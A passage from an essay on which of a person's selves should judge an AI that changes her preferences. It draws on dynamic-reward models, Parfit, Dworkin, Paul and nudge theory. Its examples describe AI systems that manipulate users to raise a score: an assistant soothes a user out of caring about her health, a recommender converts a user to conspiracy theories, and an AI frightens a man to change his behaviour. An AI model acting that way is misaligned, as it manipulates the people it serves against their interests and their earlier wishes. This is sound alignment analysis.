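# Which self counts when an AI has helped to change a person's preferences

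## The question and the terms it needs

An AI system that advises people, recommends things to them or keeps them company can change what they want. The person before the change and the person after it may then disagree about whether the system treated her well, so anyone judging the system has to decide which preferences to use. Philosophers were already asking a version of this question in the 1980s, when Derek Parfit wrote about how a person should plan for a future in which she will want different things. AI researchers came to it later, because their usual methods treat a person's preferences as fixed, even though the system's actions can change them.

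*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) opens with a user, Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future requests she makes for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget all that and order fast food.

Up to this point the assistant need not have caused anything, since people break resolutions without help. But suppose the developers trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, and in training, soothing her worries about her health produced more satisfaction than steadily encouraging her to eat well. The assistant therefore soothes her. Alice settles into a routine of unhealthy eating, feels no guilt about it, and approves of how the assistant has handled her. Her contentment is real, but the Alice who gave the original instruction would have been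 horrified and called this manipulation.

Alignment is the field's word for getting AI systems to act in accordance with people's preferences or values. The assistant is aligned with the Alice at the end and badly misaligned with the Alice at the start. Better measurement would not help much in deciding which of them should have the final word. An investigator could learn exactly what each wants, and even what Alice would have wanted with no assistant, and still not know.

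### Preferences, selves and influence

In ordinary speech, a preference is a liking for one thing over another. AI researchers usually mean a utility function or reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome or step of behaviour, with higher numbers for better ones. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) criticise this usage, partly because people construct their preferences from reasons and values rather than looking them up in a stored ranking. They also point out that it is unclear what aligning an AI with even one person means once her preferences change.

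Preferences also come in layers. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) distinguishes momentary wants, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's sense of who she is, and abstract values. On the day Alice first asks for fast food, it may well be right to let her deeper commitment to her health overrule a passing craving for a burger, because she still holds that commitment. By the end, the assistant has helped to change the commitment too, so the question of which self counts applies to it as well.

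It is unclear from the story whether the soothing changed what Alice believes or what she cares about. If it gave her the false belief that her diet is harmless, the assistant has deceived her, and one can at least ask what she would want if she knew the truth. If she knows the risks as well as she ever did but has stopped minding them, the case is harder because there is no error to correct. Most real changes are probably a mixture of the two.

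An earlier or later "self" is shorthand for the person as she is at one time, under one set of preferences, or sometimes as she would be in circumstances that never came about. It does not mean that Alice is literally several people. Carroll and colleagues use the word in this loose way and admit that it is vague and arguably misleading, but it is hard to do without.

Influence is always relative to some alternative. Kanwal and Tran cite a randomised trial, run before the 2018 US election, in which people who lost access to Facebook consumed less news, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. So Facebook influenced its users, compared with no Facebook. The influence might have been larger, smaller or in the opposite direction compared with a Facebook that ranked its posts differently. The action or policy chosen for the comparison is the baseline, and the person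 as she would have been under it is the no-influence self. Carroll and colleagues use a policy of doing nothing as their baseline. Influence in this sense isn't necessarily bad, since a good tutor influences her pupils and people go to therapists in order to be influenced.

"Authentic" is the hardest of these terms to define. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, feminist writers usually understand autonomy as moral psychologists in general do, as acting on motives, reasons or values that are one's own. An authentic preference is then one that belongs to the person in whatever sense gives it authority over how others may treat her. The definition deliberately leaves that sense open because it is disputed. One candidate is endorsement, meaning the person's approval, on reflection, of a preference or of the way she came to have it. Alice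 at the end endorses both, which makes her case difficult for anyone who thinks endorsement alone is enough to make a preference authentic.

An adaptive preference is one shaped by a person's options, as when the fox who cannot reach the grapes decides that they were sour. A transformative experience, in the philosopher L. A. Paul's sense, changes a person in two ways. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, it teaches her what the experience is like, which she could not have learned without it, and it changes her core preferences or life goals. Becoming a parent is Paul's central example, and it poses a problem for anyone who wants to decide whether to have such an experience by consulting her current preferences. Tasting vegemite for the first time does not qualify, because it probably teaches a person something without changing her core preferences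 or life goals.

### A model in which the person changes

Much of AI training is based on a mathematical model called a Markov decision process. It has a set of states *s* that the world can be in, a set of actions *a*, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, and one reward function R(s, a, s′) that scores each step from *s* to the next state *s′*. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total score. If the score stands for what a person wants, using one reward function throughout assumes that her wants don't change.

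Carroll and colleagues change two pieces of this. They add a variable θ for the person's cognitive state, which covers anything in her that affects how she evaluates what happens: preferences, but also beliefs and moods. And in place of the one reward function they put a family of them, R_θ, one for each value of θ. The transition function now has to cover the person as well as the world:

T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ)

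The model specifies how likely each combined state of the world and the person is at the next step, given their state at time *t* and what the AI does. It is called a dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP in the literature), or dynamic-reward model for short.

Each R_θ scores every possible step, including steps that happen while the person is in a cognitive state other than θ. This is realistic, since a sober person can have firm views about what her friends should do when she is drunk and demanding her car keys, and her drunk self can have views about her sober self. The scores R_θ(s, a, s′) and R_θ′(s, a, s′) may differ for the same step.

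In the main example, a system can expose a user, Bob, to conspiracy theories. At each step the system either shows him the material or does nothing. Showing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, while doing nothing leaves him in his natural state or returns him to it. The outside world has only one state, so only Bob changes. The two versions of Bob score a single step as follows.

| Who evaluates the step | The system does nothing | The system shows conspiracy content |
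|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

Natural Bob wants the system never to show him this material, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist. Influenced Bob wants the system to always show it to him, even when he has returned to his natural state.

A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it maximises the expected sum of R_θ over the whole run. The same self evaluates every step, whatever state Bob is in at the time. Over three steps, natural Bob gives a total of 30 to a system that leaves him alone and −300 to one that shows him conspiracy content every time. Influenced Bob gives −300 to the first system and 300 to the second. A mix of the two policies is not optimal for either Bob, because each Bob's total falls with every step that departs from the policy he prefers.

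Carroll and colleagues call a dynamic-reward model normatively ambiguous when no policy is optimal with respect to every cognitive state that the person could reach. If all of a person's possible selves agree on the best policy, the model is unambiguous, however much her preferences change. An ordinary decision process has a single reward function, so it is never ambiguous in this sense. Bob's case is ambiguous even though the model assumes that the designer already knows every reward function and exactly how each action changes Bob. In practice nobody knows these things, but learning them would not resolve the ambiguity.

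### Putting the person into the state

A reader who knows the mathematics may object that θ is just one more fact about the situation, so we could include it in the state, write a single reward function R(s, θ, a, s′), and return to an ordinary decision process with an ordinary best policy.

Somebody still has to fill in the values of that function. The natural way is to score each step by the preferences Bob has at that step. The expected length of the interaction alone can then determine whether the system converts Bob, even though the rule sounds neutral because it scores each moment by the preferences of whoever is living through it. Natural Bob meets the conspiracy content first and scores that step at −100. Influenced Bob scores every later step at 100. Leaving Bob alone scores 10 a step. Over two steps, converting him totals 0 and leaving him alone totals 20, so the system leaves him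 alone. Over three steps, the totals are 100 and 30, so the system converts him. Over ten, they are 800 and 100, and it converts him again.

Carroll and colleagues also build a case in which this way of scoring overrides a preference that all of a person's selves share. Suppose a man in his initial state gives 5 to a step in which the AI does nothing and 0 to a step in which it influences him. In his influenced state, he gives them 25 and 20. Both selves always prefer that the AI do nothing. But the influenced self gives higher numbers to both options, so the total rises if the AI moves him into that state and keeps him there until the last step. Over two steps, influencing him once and then stopping scores 0 + 25 = 25, while leaving him alone scores 5 + 5 = 10.

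Carroll and colleagues reject the optimistic reading that the AI has found him a state in which everything is better, because they think a person whose selves all say no deserves to have that no respected. A more basic difficulty is that the sum makes sense only if a 25 from one self and a 5 from another measure the same quantity, and it is not obvious that they do.

If natural Bob dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, he could score the first exposure at −10,000 instead of −100 so that the sum protects him. This works only until influenced Bob finds out, because he has as much reason to inflate his own scores. Natural Bob then has reason to exaggerate further, and the process never settles. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting. Stopping it would require someone to judge whose scores are honest, and anyone who could do that would hardly need the sum.

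The proposal can also be read as putting θ into the state and leaving open how R depends on it. This is harmless, but it only restates the problem. Carroll and colleagues prove that once a designer has chosen how to score whole histories of Bob and the world together, she can always rewrite the dynamic-reward model as an ordinary decision process with the same best policies. The rewriting is mechanical, but she has to choose the scoring first, and that choice needs an argument.

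### The same numbers with another story

Natural Bob seems like the one to listen to, because influenced Bob is a product of the very thing he approves of. So perhaps the model should include a rule to ignore any self that an AI's influence creates.

In Carroll and colleagues' next example, an AI personal trainer can nudge Diana, who is tired, to work out, which leaves her energised, or it can do nothing, which leaves her tired. When tired, Diana scores being left alone at 10 and a nudge at −100. When energised, she scores a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100, and she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired and will hate it.

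Diana's case has the same actions, transitions and two reward functions as Bob's, and only the labels differ. Yet many people will feel some pull towards energised Diana that they did not feel towards influenced Bob. She seems to reflect what Diana cares about on her better days, although, like influenced Bob, she exists only because the AI acted.

Carroll and colleagues ran no survey, and they claim only that intuitions about the two cases conflict at least in part. They judge showing Bob the conspiracy content to be undesirable, but find nudging Diana hard to assess. They regard leaving her on her couch as more or less acceptable, since the nudge may be paternalistic and she may have every right to be left in peace. The argument still works if the right thing to do differs between the two cases at all. A rule based only on states, transitions and reward functions has to treat the cases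 alike, so it cannot get both right.

The obvious objection is that the model leaves too much out, and that the two structures would no longer match if it included whatever makes Bob's conversion sinister and Diana's workout benign. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument depends partly on this incompleteness. They answer that it would be very hard to elicit everything relevant from a person and express it as rewards, and that two cases could share the same figures even if the figures were perfectly accurate. The objection seems right but limited. It is also a concession, because anyone who adds the missing facts must already have a view about which facts bear on a self's authority. Kanwal and Tran, who build on this model, similarly conclude that once preferences can change, alignment is underdetermined until someone decides which preferences should count.

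So the choice of self has to come from outside the formal model, and philosophers and AI researchers have proposed different ways to make it. Some defer to the earlier self, whose preferences the AI had not yet influenced. Others trust the later self, who knows what the change was like and has to live with the result. A popular compromise is to go by what the person would have come to want without the AI's influence. Another approach is to defer to a hypothetical self who knows more and reasons better than any of her actual selves. Others give every self a say, either by weighing the selves' preferences against each other or by permitting only what none of them rates worse than being left alone. Some philosophers think the search for the right self is a mistake. They look instead at how the preference came about, and ask whether the person adapted it to the few options she had or arrived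 at it by a process she directed.

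## The view that the earlier self decides

When a user first encounters an AI system, her preferences have been shaped by her parents, her friends and the software she used last year, but not by this system. From then on, the system influences every later version of her, so a later self who judges whether it behaved well is someone it helped to shape. The earlier self's judgment is free of that influence, which is most of the appeal of letting her decide.

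People also deliberately bind themselves in advance. According to research that Kanwal and Tran review, people often plan to wait for a delayed reward while every option is far off, then switch to the immediate one as the choice approaches. A person who knows she does this may want her plan to hold even if she later asks to change it. Alice bound herself in a similar way when she told her assistant to refuse any future order for unhealthy food.

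### The Russian's promise

Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, imagines a nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away unless his wife consents to revoke it, and he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him. If he loses them, he wants her to think that he has ceased to exist and that the man asking for her consent is only his later self. Years later, the ideals have faded, and the husband asks her to revoke the document and says that he releases her from the promise.

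Normally that would settle the matter, since most people believe that whoever received a promise can cancel it. Parfit allows an exception for clouded judgment. If you promise never to give me cigarettes, my begging for one doesn't release you, because I'm begging out of addiction. Odysseus tied to the mast is a similar case. But the Russian is calm, sane and middle-aged, and his wife has no reason to think his judgment is clouded.

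Parfit explains why she may still feel bound by appealing to his view of personal identity. On what he calls the Complex View, being the same person over time consists in continuities of body and mind, and the psychological connections (memories, intentions, traits of character) come in degrees. A man may be strongly connected to himself last week but only weakly to himself at twenty. When the connections are weak enough, Parfit thinks it can be more accurate to speak of two successive selves. The wife made her promise to the young man, so she is in roughly the position of someone who promised a friend, now dead, to help his children. Nobody is left who could release her from the promise.

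This gives the earlier self a great deal of authority, but it also weakens his claim. The wife may feel that she has obligations to two different people, one of whom is the man now in front of her. If the middle-aged man really is someone else in the sense that matters, it is hard to see why the young man should decide what happens to his estate. Parfit himself finds it plausible that someone who makes a promise can bind only his present self. The argument also applies only when a person has changed a great deal. Alice keeps her memories, her plans and most of her character when she stops worrying about food, so treating the Alice who gave the instruction as dead would be a stretch.

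### Margo's directive

Doctors face a version of the problem when a patient with dementia has left written instructions. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discusses Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom Andrew Firlik met as a medical student. She painted the same picture every day and read her mystery novel in what looked like random order, and Firlik thought her one of the happiest people he had ever known. Dworkin asks readers to suppose that Margo, while still competent, had signed a directive refusing lifesaving treatment if she became demented, and that she now needs such treatment but is enjoying her life.

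Dworkin (1986), in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, had already worked out the principle he would apply to her. He thinks we should let people make decisions that are bad for them because autonomy lets a person shape her life as a whole according to her own convictions. He rejects the explanation that people usually know their own interests best, since we also let them do things they admit are against their interests, such as smoking. That explanation would give an old directive little weight, because nobody is a good judge of circumstances she has never been in. On Dworkin's view, a competent person is shaping her life when she decides how others should treat her in dementia. Someone with serious dementia has lost the capacity to do this, so her present wishes cannot cancel the decision, though they still bear on what is good for her. Dworkin calls this precedent autonomy and accepts that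 it is austere. It implies that doctors who treat a patient because he now pleads to live are violating his autonomy, even if they have other good reasons to treat him.

The principle has limits that matter for AI. Dworkin imagines a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a document refusing blood transfusions even if he later begs for one. Dworkin would follow the document if the man begs while deranged. But if he is competent and begs because he finds, at that moment, that he wants to live, Dworkin would give him the blood, even if everyone is sure that he will be appalled tomorrow. He would do so because the plea is a fresh exercise of the man's autonomy. Dworkin also requires that the patient actually made the earlier decision with their present circumstances in mind. Relatives can't supply that decision by working out what would have suited the patient's character.

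The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser disagrees with Dworkin about the contented patient. *Dworkin on Dementia* (Dresser, 1995) argues that carers should sometimes disregard directives to hasten death when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives. *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (Dresser, 2018) still supports limits on such directives, partly because of the shortcomings of deciding in advance and partly because of the duty to protect people living with disabilities. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska argues in *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999) that Dworkin sets too high a standard for autonomy. Many people with Alzheimer's lose their sense of their lives as a whole but still value things, which is more than merely wanting them. On her account, people who can value things can still have a say in their lives, with other people's help in carrying out their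 decisions.

Dresser's argument is about the patient's interests, so Dworkin can reply that respecting people's autonomy sometimes goes against their interests. Jaworska's argument is a more serious problem for him, because if she is right, a patient like Margo may still have the standing to change her mind. Most users of AI systems clearly have that standing, since they are competent adults both before and after the influence, and Dworkin himself sides with the later self when the person is a competent adult.

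Dworkin's defence of the earlier self can't be combined with Parfit's. In Parfit's example, the wife is bound by her promise to the young man because he and the older man are, in a sense, different people. Dworkin needs them to be the same person, since otherwise the directive would be one person's control over another, and he says he would have to abandon many of his conclusions if identity did not survive dementia. Anyone who wants to defend the earlier self therefore has to choose between Parfit's argument, which applies only to drastic changes, and Dworkin's, which applies only when the later self has lost a capacity.

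### Scoring everything by the first preferences

In the dynamic-reward model, this view becomes a rule for scoring. Let θ₀ be the person's cognitive state when the interaction starts. The AI should then choose the policy with the highest expected value of

R_θ₀(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ₀(s₁, a₁, s₂) + …

and so on to the last step. Carroll and colleagues call this the initial-reward objective. A developer could approximate it by learning a model of what a user wants, freezing it, and then training the system to score well on the frozen model. Carroll and colleagues point out that this is one way to read a common recipe in alignment, in which developers first learn a reward function from people and then optimise it.

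Freezing Alice's preferences is meant to remove any reason for the system to tamper with them. A system that keeps learning what she wants while its actions affect her can raise its score by changing her answers. If only her answers from the first day count, what she wants later can't change how the system scores a given step, so it seems to gain nothing by influencing her.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, give a more exact account of when such an incentive exists. They draw a causal diagram and look for a path from the system's action, through the person's preferences, to the system's reward. Without such a path, the system has no incentive to control her preferences. Freezing the reward function removes the last link of the most obvious path, in which her new preferences raise the score directly. But her preferences also affect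 what she does, which affects the world that the frozen function scores. Farquhar and colleagues warn that leaving the sensitive variable out of the reward is not enough, because incentives reappear when that variable interacts with other variables.

### Lock-in

The first failure occurs when the person starts with bad preferences. Suppose that Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when he begins using the system. Judged by his initial preferences, the best policy is to show him conspiracy content at every step. Suppose also that there is a small chance he drifts back to his natural state. In that state he wants the system to stop, but the policy is still judged by his initial preferences, so the system keeps showing him the material and turns him back into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in, meaning that the system keeps a person in a set of preferences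 he would otherwise have left.

Carroll and colleagues also describe a less dramatic case, in which a therapy chatbot is trained on the initial preferences of a user called Charlie, who at that point endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot may well encourage those patterns, even if Charlie would later have questioned them. People's preferences change a good deal over a lifetime even without AI. Kanwal and Tran cite studies in which adolescents are especially sensitive to rewards and to their peers, while older people care more about meaningful relationships. A model trained only on someone's preferences at sixteen would therefore be a poor guide to what that person wants at forty.

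The system shows Bob the content because it scores well, and his conversion is a side effect. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, the system acts to keep a person's preferences fixed. A human and a robot cook together in a video game, and the human comes to enjoy whatever he has been doing. His taste for handling onions is a number θ between 0 and 1. On top of the game's score, he gets θ points of enjoyment for each onion he puts in a pot and 1 − θ for each plated soup he delivers. He starts at θ = 0, caring only about plates. Each onion he handles moves θ halfway towards 1, so after one onion θ is ½, and he may then prefer to spend his time on onions and deliver fewer plates. That is a loss by his initial preferences, so a robot that maximises them has reason to block him from touching the first onion, even where trying it would have let the pair do better. The robot would be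 preventing a change that the human would have made by himself through ordinary exploration.

An obvious fix is to update the frozen model from time to time. Carroll and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because a locked-in person may simply confirm the preferences the system has kept from changing, as influenced Bob would if he were asked again next year.

The example also shows a weakness in the appeal to an untouched self. The earlier self is only earlier than some chosen date, and other systems may have influenced it before then. Bob is untouched by this system, but he may have got his preferences from the previous one. Likewise, a user who installs a new app after a decade of using recommendation feeds does not start out as a neutral judge.

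### Derek gets his wish

In the second failure, the system changes the person by serving his earlier preferences. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with a case adapted from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will find that he dislikes it.

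The model has two outside states (Derek writes poetry or he doesn't), two cognitive states (ambitious and unhappy) and two actions (encourage him or do nothing). Derek starts out ambitious and not writing. The best policy by ambitious Derek's scoring is to encourage him at every step. The encouragement makes him a poet, and a poet's life turns him into unhappy Derek, who scores each further step of it at −10. After a hundred such steps his total by his own scoring is −1,000, and the assistant is still encouraging him. Carroll and colleagues judge this outcome undesirable and would rather the assistant left him alone. The best policy by his initial preferences would be the same if unhappy Derek scored each step at −10,000, because those scores never enter the sum.

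The assistant gains nothing from Derek's aversion, which is a side effect of the poetry. Farquhar and colleagues say that a system with no incentive to control a person's preferences may still change them systematically in this way. They argue that removing the incentive is safe only if the preferences are stable, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, since most people can think critically when influences pull them in many directions. Derek's liking for his own life is not stable in this sense. Carroll and colleagues doubt that preferences are stable in many real settings, and cite Farquhar and colleagues' simulated recommender as evidence.

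In a stranger example, which Carroll and colleagues admit is implausible, the AI changes a man's preferences in order to change his behaviour. The man wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks only one, which he scores at −1. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for. The AI can frighten him about dehydration until he aims for three. He then drinks two, as he first wanted, and his initial preferences score the result at 0. But he is now anxious and still short of his new target, so his new preferences score the same two units at −5. The AI has improved his life by his original standard by making him worse off by his new one. Freezing the reward function did not prevent this, because the reward still depended on his behaviour, which the AI could influence by changing his preferences.

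### What a defender can give up

A defender of the earlier self could reply that these are failures of the formula. The function R_θ₀ scores actions and outside states, but does not account for what the person thinks about becoming someone else. Carroll and colleagues list this as a limitation of their model and suggest letting reward functions evaluate changes from one reward function to another. With that change, the water drinker would presumably give a very low score to being frightened into a new target, and the AI would not do it. Derek's case is harder to answer, because he already knew that poetry might make him unhappy and wanted it anyway. The defender may have to say that he got what he asked for. That answer is not absurd, since people do knowingly choose hard vocations, but it is hard to give to a man who has been miserable for a hundred steps.

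Dworkin's requirement of an actual decision suggests another way to weaken the view, which is to limit the earlier self's authority to matters she foresaw. Charlie never considered whether he wanted his outlook preserved against his own later doubts, so his early preferences would not entitle the chatbot to preserve it. Likewise, the cook never forbade himself to try onions. This limit prevents most accidental lock-in, but it doesn't help if influenced Bob explicitly says that the system should convert him again if he ever recovers. To disregard that instruction, we would have to say that Bob was a bad judge when he gave it, and we can't infer that from his being the earlier self.

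I think the most useful concession a defender can make is to stop treating the earlier self's wishes as something to maximise. The Russian's wife promised only to refuse one request, not to keep her husband a socialist, and it would be bizarre for her to hide his newspapers to keep him one. Her promise limits what she may do, while under the initial-reward objective the AI does whatever produces the highest score, including managing the person. Both failures come from that difference. An assistant that only declined to do certain things at the earlier self's request would not push Bob back or spend years urging Derek on. It would also be much less capable, since the earlier self's wishes would no longer guide it in the many situations she never mentioned.

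Alice asked for help with eating better, and the assistant talked her out of caring. By the standard her earlier self set, the assistant was clearly wrong from its first reassurance. Whether it should place her fast-food order is a harder question. An assistant that maximised her initial preferences would always refuse, whatever reasons she later had. On the narrower view, her instruction still applies because she foresaw precisely this request. But she is a competent adult and nothing obvious clouds her judgment, so she can cancel the instruction on Dworkin's account and on the ordinary view of promises that Parfit describes. If she had simply changed her mind, the assistant should place the order.

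Alice's assistant helped to change her mind, though. Suppose the Russian's wife had spent ten years wearing down his socialism, and then gladly accepted his permission to revoke the document. Few people would think she had kept faith with him, and they wouldn't need a theory of successive selves to say so. They would object to what she did to him, and their objection would be just as strong if he had already been the older man when she made the promise. The same objection gives Alice's assistant a reason not to treat her new request as a release. It can decline to order the burger, and she can still buy one herself.

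## The view that the later self decides

When Alice told her assistant to refuse any order for unhealthy food, she could only guess what it would be like to live without guilt about what she ate. The Alice who later asks for a burger knows what that is like, and she is also the one who will eat it and live with the effects on her health. Most people reason this way about their own pasts. Few adults would let the person they were at fifteen overrule them, usually because they think they knew too little at that age.

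### What only experience can teach

The best argument for the later self starts from L. A. Paul's account of transformative experience. In *Becoming a Vampire*, Paul (2014) asks the reader to imagine a single chance to become a vampire, through one painless and irreversible bite. Vampires have new senses and immortal strength, but they must drink blood and avoid sunlight. The reader's friends have all accepted. They say that they would never go back, and that a mere human can't understand what it is like.

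In standard decision theory, a rational chooser multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each option and picks the option with the highest total. When the choice concerns her own life, much of an outcome's value lies in what it would be like to live it. But some experiences are so unlike anything she has known that she can learn what they are like only by having them. In a talk for the website Edge, Paul gives the example of durian, a fruit that some people find repulsive and others call the king of fruits. Someone who has never tasted it can't choose between durian and pineapple by asking which taste she prefers. Paul describes the utility of tasting durian as undefined for her. This is a worse problem than uncertainty, because a gambler who doesn't know which horse will win can still say what a win is worth to her, while someone who has never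 tasted durian can't assign a value to tasting it.

A bad breakfast matters little, so she may as well flip a coin. Having a first child is a much bigger decision, but Paul thinks it has the same structure. A parent's attachment depends on the particular child, who doesn't exist yet, so a woman can't predict hers by imagining holding her baby. Parenthood also tends to change what people care about. Paul describes someone who loves her child-free life and thinks of it as part of who she is. If all the research shows that she would rate her life far higher as a parent, it seems she should replace her present self with the future one to maximise utility.

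A defender of the later self would tell the child-free woman to have a child, because the parent she becomes will know what parenthood is like and she doesn't. Paul doesn't give this advice. She thinks following it would alienate the woman from herself, and she distrusts the vampires' enthusiasm because they now have vampires' preferences. Paul's argument gives reason to doubt the earlier self's judgment, but it doesn't show that the later self judges well. The later self is ignorant too, because she knows only the life she got. A mother of fifty may remember being child-free at thirty, but she doesn't know what it is like to be child-free at her current age.

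Paul advises us to "choose based on whether we want to discover who we'll become", so the woman should ask whether she wants to find out what she would be like as a parent, not whether she would enjoy it. Rushton, in *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience*, quotes Paul as saying that even choices that bring hardship are "not without revelation", so discovery has some value even when things go badly. Kauppinen, in *What's So Great About Experience?*, objects that this value is too small to justify life choices, because much more important goods, such as achievement, are at stake. He seems right about parenthood, since few people would have a child mainly to learn about themselves.

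For AI, it matters more that Paul lets the earlier self decide whether to find out who they would become. Bob never chose to find out who he would be as a conspiracy theorist. A system that converts him makes that choice for him, which Paul's proposal does not justify.

### Whether anyone can tell her in advance

The later self loses some of her advantage if the earlier self can find out what to expect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several replies to Paul along these lines. A prospective parent may have helped to raise a much younger sibling, or may know from graduate school what it is like to be short of sleep and money. She may also be able to rely on other people's reports, even if she doesn't fully understand them. The philosophers Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa imagine a mystery box that everyone enjoys looking into, although nobody can describe what they saw. It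 seems rational to take a look.

Paul answers that parenthood won't be transformative for someone whose earlier experiences were similar enough to teach her what it is like. That is fair, though it means the argument covers fewer people. Paul also says that someone who looks in the box because everyone else liked it is relying on the others' values and not on her own sense of what it will be like. This will mostly persuade readers who already think that a person has to base choices about her own life on what she expects the experience to be like for her.

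The philosopher Sarah Moss raises a more technical difficulty. Someone facing a transformative experience may have no idea which of her traits put her in an unusual group, so she may not know whether the overall statistics apply to her. Suppose half of the people who give birth call the experience miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A pregnant woman doesn't know that her own chance is one half unless she knows that she will have an epidural.

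Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, argues that AI advice can't make transformative choices rational, even if the system is free of bias and draws correct conclusions from whatever data exist.

Villiger starts with the data. Utilities have no natural zero or unit, so a figure from another parent means as little as a temperature of 30 on an unknown scale. To translate it, a prospective parent would need two fixed points common to both scales, and Villiger doubts that there are any. Verbal ratings, from "extremely unliked" to "extremely liked", are easier to interpret, but people may use the words differently, and liking is only part of value. Predicting her preferences from other people's behaviour works no better, because the people who chose parenthood didn't know which option was best for them either.

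Villiger then considers a system that also reads the woman's messages and posts and tracks what she watches. It might find that she watches a lot of baby videos. To predict anything from this, it needs a generalisation, such as that people who watch more baby videos value parenthood more, which has to come from other people. She has never been a parent, so a generalisation drawn only from her own past wouldn't be about parenthood. The prediction therefore rests on either other people's values or values of hers that don't concern this choice. A chatbot that imitates her as a parent wouldn't help much, because she would learn at least as much from a real parent who used to be like her.

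This is too strict about where a prediction may come from. Doctors use other patients' records to predict how a patient will respond to treatment, and a patient who trusts a good forecast isn't irrational. Villiger anticipates this objection and grants, for the sake of argument, that the system could accurately predict both how much the woman would value parenthood and how her other values would shift. She would still have to decide how much weight to give her current preferences and how much to give the ones she would acquire. He regards this as a normative question that AI cannot answer.

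His point also counts against deferring to the later self. If she deserves authority because she knows more, an earlier self who knew everything in advance would deserve just as much. The two selves might still disagree, because they care about different things.

### Better off, as judged by themselves

The later-self view also appears in public policy. A nudge is a way of presenting choices that steers people without removing any options, such as listing the healthy dishes at the top of a menu. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who made the idea popular in their book *Nudge* (2008), wrote that nudges should make people better off, as judged by themselves. Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, spells this out as a hypothetical test, on which a nudge is legitimate if the person would assent to it afterwards under ideal conditions. She would have all the relevant evidence, as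 much time to reflect as she needed and unlimited powers of calculation, and she would be free of temptation, attachment to the status quo and other irrational ways of thinking.

Nobody could carry out this test on a real person, and somebody has to decide what counts as irrational. Pettigrew gives the example of a worker who pays £140 a month into a pension and would pay £200 if nudged. She would rather not pay more, because she cares little about her distant future. If that attitude is irrational, her idealised self won't share it and may well approve of the nudge, but if it is a legitimate preference, her idealised self will keep it and may object. Pettigrew also thinks we should ask people whether they are glad about the nudge, and not only about the choice, because they can be glad that they saved more and still resent being nudged.

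Many nudges easily pass the test of the later self's approval. *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) describes Luke, who has heart disease, forgets his medication and is very glad that his doctor texts him reminders. The reminders help him do what he already wanted to do, so his earlier and later selves agree.

In the case that Pettigrew calls Happy Parent, a man values remaining child-free more than becoming a parent. Without a child, he would have more time for his friends and for volunteering, and more money for the causes he cares about. The government nudges him to adopt anyway. He bonds with the child and comes to prefer this life to the one he gave up, so afterwards he is glad of the nudge. Asking him under ideal conditions would make no difference, because he isn't confused, biased or short of evidence. The view therefore permits the nudge, which Pettigrew thinks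 is wrong. The government pushed the man towards an end he didn't have, knowing that the push would give him that end. Asking him beforehand as well would block the nudge, but then the later self would no longer be the one who decides.

Sunstein acknowledges that a nudge can create the preference that later approves of it. He describes Mary, who is automatically enrolled in a cheap Bronze health insurance plan. She prefers it and has no wish to switch. In a parallel world, she is enrolled in an expensive Gold plan and prefers that. She will agree that she is better off with whichever plan she gets, so no one can use her approval to decide which plan to give her. Sunstein also cites the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the defeated hero loves Big Brother. He proposes looking directly at people's welfare, or at what informed people choose when they have to make an active choice.

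He still thinks the test is useful for ruling out nudges. If an employer rearranges the cafeteria so that people take salad, and they don't like the salad, the nudge fails the test. The economist Robert Sugden (2017), in *Better off, as judged by themselves*, replies that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two readings of their criterion, and that their book would have been less persuasive if they had kept to either one.

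Mary's problem is worse when the stakes are higher. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, conclude that the criterion is indeterminate for transformative experiences, because people might be happy with their choice either way. They suggest that a direct assessment of welfare may settle such cases, despite serious questions about whether the values involved can be compared. That may be sensible, but it means the later self no longer decides. Each possible later self would be content with her own life, so the choice between them has to rest on something other than their contentment.

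### Scoring each moment by whoever lives it

The same difficulty arises with AI advisers. Sunstein (2025), in *Brave New World?*, is hopeful about "choice engines", AI tools that would help consumers overcome poor information and biases, including biases that lead people to harm their future selves. Such a tool would also have some influence over what those future selves are like.

In the dynamic-reward model, there are two ways to favour later selves. One is the scoring rule from Bob's case, under which each self scores the steps she lives through. The AI then maximises the expected value of

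R_θ₀(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ₁(s₁, a₁, s₂) + …

Carroll and colleagues call this the real-time objective. They argue that recommendation systems come close to using it when they are trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system to earn more reward over time. The reward is usually engagement, such as clicks, and each click comes from the user as he is at that moment.

Under this rule, as before, the system leaves Bob alone over two steps and converts him over three. Over H steps, converting him yields

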